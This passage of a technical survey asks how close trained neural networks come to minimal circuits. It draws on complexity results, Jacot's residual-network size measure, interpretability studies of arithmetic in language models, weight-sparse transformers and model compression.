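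It is also unknown whether the problem is NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as everything else in NP. Kabanets and Cai (2000), in *Circuit minimization problem*, argued that proving that it is would imply strong lower bounds on circuit size that seem out of reach of current techniques. Ilango considers the result in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* the strongest evidence yet that the problem is NP-complete, but the proof applies to a modified setting where circuits have access to a shared random function.

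The version with missing table entries is more relevant to neural networks, because training data rarely cover every input. Carmosino and colleagues mention that Ilango proved in 2020 that this version is hard if the exponential-time hypothesis holds. The hypothesis was a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logical formulas. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that an OpenAI proof refuted it in October 2026. But a later proof that doesn't need the hypothesis shows that the version with missing entries is NP-hard under randomised reductions. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), which concerns circuits without NOT gates, appeared three months before the refutation and relied on a randomised form of the hypothesis.

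### Could a trained network be smaller?

With a trained network in hand, one can try an easier problem, which is to find the smallest network of the same kind that computes the same function. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, solved it for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. With a single input, such a network computes

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i)$$

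The network can lose a neuron without changing the function in only four cases:

- $a_i$ is zero, so the neuron has no effect.
- $b_i$ is zero, so the neuron's output is constant and can become part of $d$.
- Two neurons have the same $b$ and $c$, so they can merge.
- One neuron's $b$ and $c$ are minus the other's, so they can also merge.

For example, $3\tanh(2x+1) + 4\tanh(-2x-1)$ equals $-\tanh(2x+1)$, which needs one neuron instead of two. Sorting the neurons and applying these rules gives the smallest equivalent network in roughly $h \log h$ steps.

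However, trained weights are rarely exactly equal or exactly zero, so in practice it is more useful to know whether the network is close to a compressible one. Farrugia-Roberts therefore lets every weight move by up to $\varepsilon$ and looks for the setting of the weights that needs the fewest neurons. Deciding whether some setting in that range needs at most $r$ neurons is NP-complete.

The difficulty is in choosing which neurons to merge. Suppose three neurons have the same $c$, their values of $b$ are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and each weight can move by 0.1. All three can move to 2.1 and become one neuron. But a greedy method that starts from 2.0 and merges every neuron within 0.1 leaves out the third and ends up with two. The better grouping is obvious with three neurons, but with thousands there may be no fast way to find it. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Farrugia-Roberts notes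 that good approximations are often possible for such problems.

Even the exact answer would cover only nearby weights in the same architecture. Certifying that a network is as compact as possible by circuit size requires proving that no smaller circuit does the task, and such lower bounds are very weak. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, all the bounds proved for problems of this kind before November 2026 grew only in proportion to the number of inputs. That month, an OpenAI model proved the first that grows faster, for checking whether all the items in a list are different. It grows as $n$ times a power of $\log n$, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) lists the exponent as unknown.

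So if a trained network with 1,000 inputs amounts to a circuit with a billion gates, known methods couldn't rule out a 100,000-gate circuit for the same function. The exceptions are functions with a special structure, such as parity, and tiny functions, such as the two-bit multiplication table that Elser and Lal checked by exhaustive search.

### Averages of many circuits

Jacot changes the problem by looking at functions with real-valued outputs and allowing some error. Let $C(f,\varepsilon)$ be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that approximates $f$ to within an average error of $\varepsilon$. The function has rate $\gamma$ if, for some constant $c$,

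$$C(f,\varepsilon) \le c\,\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$$

Halving the error then takes up to 4 times as many gates if $\gamma$ is 2, and up to 16 times as many if $\gamma$ is 4. Jacot estimates that $\gamma$ is about 18 for language modelling, based on how slowly language models improve with more data. The estimate is loose because the formula behind it gives an upper limit on the squared error of an ideal learner, and real models might improve slowly for other reasons.

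Jacot then defines the size of a function, written $\|f\|_{M^\gamma}$, as the smallest number for which

$$C(f,\varepsilon) \le \left(\frac{\|f\|_{M^\gamma}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\gamma}$$

at every $\varepsilon$. The central discovery is that when $\gamma$ is above 2,

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^m f_i\Big\|_{M^\gamma} \le c_\gamma \sum_{i=1}^m \|f_i\|_{M^\gamma}$$

where $c_\gamma$ doesn't depend on $m$. A set is convex if it contains every average of its members. The theorem means that the functions of size at most 1 form a convex set up to a constant, because any average of them has size at most $c_\gamma$. This is surprising because the obvious way to compute the average of a million functions is to build all million circuits.

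The proof replaces the full average with a random sample. Simple sampling would make the circuit too large, because it needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ functions, each computed to high accuracy. To avoid this, Jacot splits each function into a rough approximation and a series of ever finer corrections. The fine corrections need large circuits, but their values are small, so a few samples are enough to average them well.

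Suppose $\gamma$ is 4. Each step to a coarser correction takes 8 times as many samples, but each sample needs only a sixteenth as many gates, so each coarser level uses half as many gates in total. All the levels together therefore use less than twice as many gates as the finest one, however many functions are averaged. The expected error over random samples is small, so at least one set of samples has an error that small, and the final circuit uses that set. If $\gamma$ is below 2, the coarser levels take up most of the gates and the argument fails. Jacot calls the range above 2 "harder than Monte Carlo", after the standard name for random sampling.

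Convexity usually makes a problem easier to solve, because a convex loss over a convex set has no bad local minima, but it doesn't make this search fast. Jacot describes a method that builds a function by adding one simple circuit at a time, and the number of circuits to choose from grows exponentially with their size. In the worst case, this method would take more than polynomial time.

### How much of a network can go

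Gradient descent can't adjust a circuit directly, since a gate is either there or not. Jacot therefore turns to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running list of numbers instead of replacing it:

$$\alpha_\ell = \alpha_{\ell-1} + W_\ell\,\mathrm{ReLU}(V_\ell\,\alpha_{\ell-1})$$

Here $\alpha_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and $W_\ell$ and $V_\ell$ are that layer's weights. The next step is to measure how many weights one could remove without changing the output much. A simple version multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output responds to it, then adds up the results:

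$$R_{lin}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i|\,\left\|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta_i}\right\|$$

One can shrink the network by deleting weights at random, with a lower chance of deleting those with large terms in this sum, and scaling up the remaining weights to compensate. Keeping about $R_{lin}^2/\varepsilon^2$ weights is enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. With $R_{lin} = 10$ and an error of 0.1, that is 10,000 weights, whether the network started with a million or a trillion.

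This calculation assumes that the output responds to the weights along a straight line, which fails for large changes. For the proofs, Jacot uses a more cautious measure:

$$R(\theta)^{2/3} = \min_D \Big[\|D_0W_{in}S\|_1^{2/3} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|D_\ell\,|W_\ell|\,|V_\ell|\,C_{\ell-1}\big\|_1^{2/3} + \|W_{out}C_L\|_1^{2/3}\Big]$$

$C_\ell$ contains the largest value that each number in the list can reach, $D_\ell$ gives an upper limit on how strongly the output can react to each number, and $S$ contains the ranges of the inputs. The weights $W_{in}$ bring the input into the list, and the weights $W_{out}$ read out the answer. As before, a weight counts for more if it is large, receives large inputs and has a strong effect on the output.

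### From a thousand gates to a million

The main theorem links this measure to circuit size in both directions. Let $\|f\|_{R^\omega}$ be finite if, for every $\varepsilon$, some residual network approximates $f$ to within $\varepsilon$ with $R(\theta)$ at most a constant times $\varepsilon^{1-\omega}$. Then for any $\omega$ above 1 and any small positive $\delta$,

$$\|f\|_{M^{2\omega+\delta}} + \|f\|_{C^{1/\omega}} \;\lesssim\; \|f\|_{R^\omega} \;\lesssim\; \|f\|_{M^{\omega-\delta}_{2/3}} + \|f\|_{C^{1/(\omega-\delta)}}$$

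where $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The terms with a $C$ measure how sharply the output can change as the input changes.

The right-hand half means that if a function is smooth enough and small circuits approximate it, then residual networks with a small $R$ also approximate it. The left-hand half means that if residual networks with a small $R$ approximate a function, then the function must be fairly smooth and fairly small circuits also approximate it.

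The two halves don't quite match, because the rate is about $\omega$ on the right and $2\omega$ on the left. Suppose the best circuit for an error of 0.01 has 1,000 gates. Turning it into a residual network gives an $R$ of roughly $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$. Pruning that network back into a circuit leaves roughly $10^2/0.01^2 = 1{,}000{,}000$ gates. So minimising $R$ only guarantees a circuit whose size is about the square of the smallest possible, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

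The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the task. A circuit of a million gates is no better than a lookup table for a function of 20 bits, since the table has about a million entries, but it is vastly smaller than the table for a function of 1,000 bits. If the smallest circuit has a billion gates, the guarantee allows $10^{18}$ gates, which is far too loose for Christiano's argument about the smallest circuit.

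The theorem requires the function to be smooth, so it doesn't guarantee a network with a small $R$ for a function that jumps suddenly from 0 to 1, even though such a function may need very few gates. The subscript 2/3 marks a way of counting gates that penalises depth, so 1,000 gates spread evenly over 100 layers count as 10,000. Jacot thinks this penalty is probably an artefact of the proof.

The squaring may also happen only when the intermediate steps of the best circuit are very irregular, as Jacot suspects. If a function is a chain of smooth steps, each with $d$ inputs and $k$ derivatives, minimising $R$ guarantees a rate of $(d+3)/k$, while the optimum is $d/k$. With nine inputs and three derivatives, the rates are 4 and 3, so at an error of 0.1 the guarantee is about 10,000 gates and the optimum is about 1,000.

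### What a convergence proof still needs

All of this is about the weights with the smallest $R$. For a proof that gradient descent finds them, Jacot says several pieces are missing:

- **A better measure.** $R_{lin}$ has a gradient and is convex as a measure of functions, but it lacks a rigorous two-sided bound. $R$ has the bound, but it is hard to differentiate and not exactly convex. A proof would need one measure with all three properties.
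- **A link from functions to weights.** Convexity holds in the space of functions, whereas training moves through weights. Jacot's preliminary work suggests that the barriers between weight settings vanish in a suitable limit, but this isn't proved.
- **An escape from saddle points.** Jacot expects this to be the main difficulty. Furman and colleagues' work on parity suggests how hard it could be, since a saddle point can have a way down that is almost perfectly flat.

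A proof that covered every small circuit and a feasible amount of training would also break cryptography. In the earlier example, the pseudorandom function has a circuit with 10,000 gates, while a random function needs 27 billion. Even a method that only guaranteed a circuit no larger than the square of the minimum size would tell the two apart, because it would find a circuit with at most 100 million gates for the pseudorandom function. If pseudorandom functions exist, any convergence theorem has to leave out some small circuits or allow an enormous network or training time.

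Parity is an example that doesn't depend on cryptography. Jacot turns any logic circuit into a residual network by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign, and proves that the network's $R$ is at most proportional to the circuit's depth-penalised size. Parity over any subset of 30 bits therefore has a residual network with a modest $R$. But the variance bound for parities applies to residual networks too. Adding $R$ to the loss wouldn't help, because the gradient of $R$ at given weights is the same for every target.

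### Does training already build circuits greedily?

Jacot goes further and suggests that ordinary training already minimises circuit size greedily. On this view, each escape from a saddle point adds one new sub-circuit, much as the Frank-Wolfe algorithm repeatedly finds the single component that lowers the loss fastest and adds some of it. By Jacot's count, searching for five 10-gate circuits separately involves about $3 \times 10^{25}$ candidates, compared with about $10^{194}$ for one 50-gate circuit. Even $3 \times 10^{25}$ candidates are far too many to search by brute force, so gradient descent would also need some way to find each sub-circuit.

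The best support comes from simpler networks. Li and colleagues showed that matrix factorisation started from tiny weights follows a greedy search for low rank, and SGD learns Abbe and colleagues' staircase functions one term at a time. But greedy learning doesn't always end at the smallest solution, as Arora and colleagues' rank-2 example shows, and it depends on each piece being useful when training adds it. Jacot hopes that networks can also learn long chains of simple circuits, but notes that this seems to require intermediate results that correlate with the final answer. But in a parity of three or more bits, the XOR of any two bits is uncorrelated with the answer.

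The usual training loss doesn't include $R$ either, and weight decay penalises a large weight equally whether or not it affects the output. Shaw and colleagues' transformer, which has residual connections, missed a far more compact solution for parity. That result counts against the broad idea that training finds compact algorithms, but it doesn't refute Jacot, because Shaw and colleagues used a different objective and measured bits rather than gates or $R$.

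Jacot's paper contains no experiments and bases its claim about greedy learning on "early inquiries". The claim could be tested fairly directly, since $R_{lin}$ can be computed from just the weights and the gradients of the output. One could build a residual network by hand from a known small circuit, train the same architecture from random weights, and compare the two networks' $R_{lin}$ values. If the trained network's value stayed close to the hand-built network's as the circuits got larger, the greedy account would be much more convincing.

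## Arithmetic and sparse circuits in language models

Nobody knows the smallest network that could do what a large language model does, so there is no hand-built solution to compare a trained one with. Researchers can still check whether a model's mechanism for a narrow task, such as adding two numbers, looks like a compact algorithm. They can also train a model with far fewer weights, or compress a finished one, and see what it loses.

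### How language models add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched for the parts of language models that do arithmetic by copying internal activity from one problem into another and recording which parts changed the answer. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of 16 layers were enough to do one operation such as addition.

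Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and another might respond because the first number is even. Each makes some answers slightly more likely, and together they favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics were already the main mechanism at the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, and further training kept refining them. The model showed no sign of the late switch to a general algorithm that small networks make on modular addition.

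Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, and the others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. For 36 + 59, the circle of period 10 puts 36 at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle of period 100, the two numbers add up to 0.95 of a turn, the position of 95.

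Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks. They show that attention heads bring the two helices together and that later layers contain a helix for the sum, but they couldn't isolate the central step, in which the model turns the two helices into the one for the sum. They accept that the models may combine the clock with other methods. The helix for the sum mattered least in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models at addition (98%, against 80.5% for GPT-J).

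In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other uses a memorised table of one-digit sums to work out that it ends in 5. Combining them gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence about its mechanism.

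The model also reuses its addition features outside explicit arithmetic problems. The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the volume number plus 1959 gives 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Sharing one feature between both contexts is more compact than learning a separate one for each, and it counts against the idea that large models' representations are fractured throughout. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the roughly one in four prompts where their method gave a satisfying picture.

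### Do these accounts conflict?

The findings of Kantamneni and Tegmark and of Nikankin and colleagues conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be responding to a wave of period 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be responding to a slower wave. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons with combinations of such waves, the model did about 75% as well as with the original inputs. Haiku's two paths also fit this picture, since the last digit has period 10 and the rough size changes slowly. The researchers still disagree about whether the pieces amount to a single algorithm, and Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of a larger collection of rules.

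Later work hasn't settled this. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites evidence of attention heads that specialise in carrying in models with 7 billion parameters, which favours the algorithmic explanation, but *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes addition as the noisy rounding of a continuous quantity that tracks the carry. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows why finding circles isn't enough. Wave patterns appear in the number representations of all kinds of language models, but only some combinations of data, architecture, optimiser and tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) arrange the numbers so that a simple linear readout can separate them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem. The three detailed studies cover models from 2024 or earlier, and today's much stronger models may add differently. Nikankin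 and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark also used only numbers that fit in a single token, so their findings may not apply to models that read numbers one digit at a time.

On either account, the mechanism is far from compact by parameter count. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J could solve 80% of the problems with 4,587 of its neurons, about 1% of the total. Each neuron has 4,096 incoming weights, so GPT-J uses about 19 million weights for sums below 200. AdderBoard's contestants trained a network with 57 parameters to add ten-digit numbers, and a table of all 10,000 of GPT-J's sums would take about 76,000 bits. These comparisons overstate the waste, because the same neurons probably do other work and GPT-J also has to recognise that a piece of text calls for addition.

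### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Training can fail to find a way to multiply even when a network could represent one. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer with two layers and four attention heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on 80,800 problems, it got only about 1% right, even on the problems it had trained on. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

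To see what the network has to learn, number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. The running total for column $k$ is

$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{t_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the last term is the carry from the previous column, and the answer digit is the last digit of $t_k$. For 12 × 34, the first total is 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8. The second is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The third is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

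When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the last digit of the answer depends on one product of digits. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten such products, four from its own column and six that affect it through the carry. A model trained in the ordinary way quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later learned the third from the right, but it never learned the other four.

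Bai and colleagues found two changes to training that worked. The first included the written steps of the calculation in the training examples, then removed a few more of them on each pass through the data until only the problem and the answer remained. The same small architecture then got every test problem right. The second used no written steps and instead added a term to the loss that trained two attention heads to encode the running total in a form that a linear readout could extract. Accuracy reached 99%.

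The network that learned from written steps computes products of digit pairs in its first layer and stores them at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer retrieves the products it needs for each digit of the answer. Storing a product helps little until the second layer can retrieve it, which may be why ordinary training doesn't build this mechanism.

So the small architecture had enough capacity. The ordinary loss would also have been lower for the successful weights, because they predict nearly every digit correctly. Ordinary training didn't reach them, and adding ten layers didn't help. But this doesn't prove that ordinary training can never reach them. Bai and colleagues describe the failed network as stuck in a local optimum because its loss stopped falling, but the loss would also appear to stop falling near a very flat saddle point. They also cite a model with 2 billion parameters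 that levelled off at 95%, so some combination of scale, data and earlier training does help.

The layout of the problem also matters. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication seems to require information from distant positions only because of how people present it to the network. In long multiplication on paper, each step uses two digits and a carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer learned to represent the carry explicitly when the format put a space before each digit of the answer. The network could hold the carry at that space before writing the digit. On this view, large language models may rely on heuristics because their training data never required them to learn to carry systematically.

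### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to get compact mechanisms by limiting the number of nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Starting with dense models and making them sparse gradually, usually over the first half of training, helped a lot. As with the networks that copy a known teacher, spare weights seem to make a small solution easier to reach, even if they are later set to zero.

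Gao and colleagues then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss on the task below a fixed level, and counted the connections that remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another identifies its kind, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

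The factor of 16 probably exaggerates how wasteful dense models are. The method removes whole neurons and channels, not single connections, so any connection between two surviving parts of a dense model counts, however weak. Still, ordinary training clearly doesn't produce circuits like these.

A compact circuit can also implement a crude rule. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, one model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average falls in a long list, so the model closes a nested list with one bracket when it needs two. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar rule. Even this sparse circuit had two attention layers that did nearly the same job, so Gao and colleagues removed one by hand and strengthened the other to compensate.

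Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because today's chips work best on dense blocks of numbers and partly because many neurons die during training. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the ability of the leading models. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Sparsity doesn't minimise description length either, because one also has to record which weights are not zero, which takes roughly 10 bits for each if one in 1,000 survives. The main benefit is that people can understand the resulting model. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the surviving weights have individual meanings that people can state, far more than in dense models.

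### How far can a finished model shrink?

Companies routinely compress language models after training. Urdshals and colleagues cite versions of Meta's Llama models that use about half the memory because they store each weight in fewer bits. They also cite evidence that removing about half of a model's weights can roughly double its speed on suitable chips.

Their own theory links the number of bits to the learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which is smaller for simpler models. For a model with $d$ weights and an allowed rise in loss of $\varepsilon$, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

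$$\frac{\lambda}{d} \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For a network with a million weights and an allowed rise in loss of 0.001, an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, where $\lambda$ is 500,000, needs about 5 bits per weight. If $\lambda$ is 100,000, about 1 bit per weight is enough.

In the Pythia models, the estimated coefficient generally rose during training, and later versions were harder to compress. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' sparse models, more training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. So over these stretches of training, the models' structure was growing rather than becoming simpler. The link between the coefficient and compressibility was weaker for other kinds of compression. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with low-rank versions, the largest model's compressibility levelled off late in training while its coefficient kept rising.

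If a model performs equally well with half the bits, training did not find the most compact weights by that measure. But compression often makes performance worse. Urdshals and colleagues allowed the loss to rise by 0.5, which cuts the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token by about 40%. A model compressed that far is worse than the original, so its size is not an upper bound on the minimum size of a model that performs as well as the original.

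Even lossless compression wouldn't show how far a trained network is from the most compact solution. Rounding weights, deleting attention heads and lowering ranks all start from the mechanism the network learned and keep most of it. If a network had learned parity as a lookup table, rounding the entries would make the table smaller but wouldn't turn it into a chain of XOR gates.

The learning coefficient doesn't solve this problem, because researchers estimate it near the trained weights, and a much smaller solution could lie far away. The estimates may be biased, because they depend on settings with no agreed correct value. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer. The minimum size also depends on what the model has to do. Much of a language model's capacity goes into memorising text, so a network that kept only the ability to add or write code could be far smaller than any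 good compression of the whole model.
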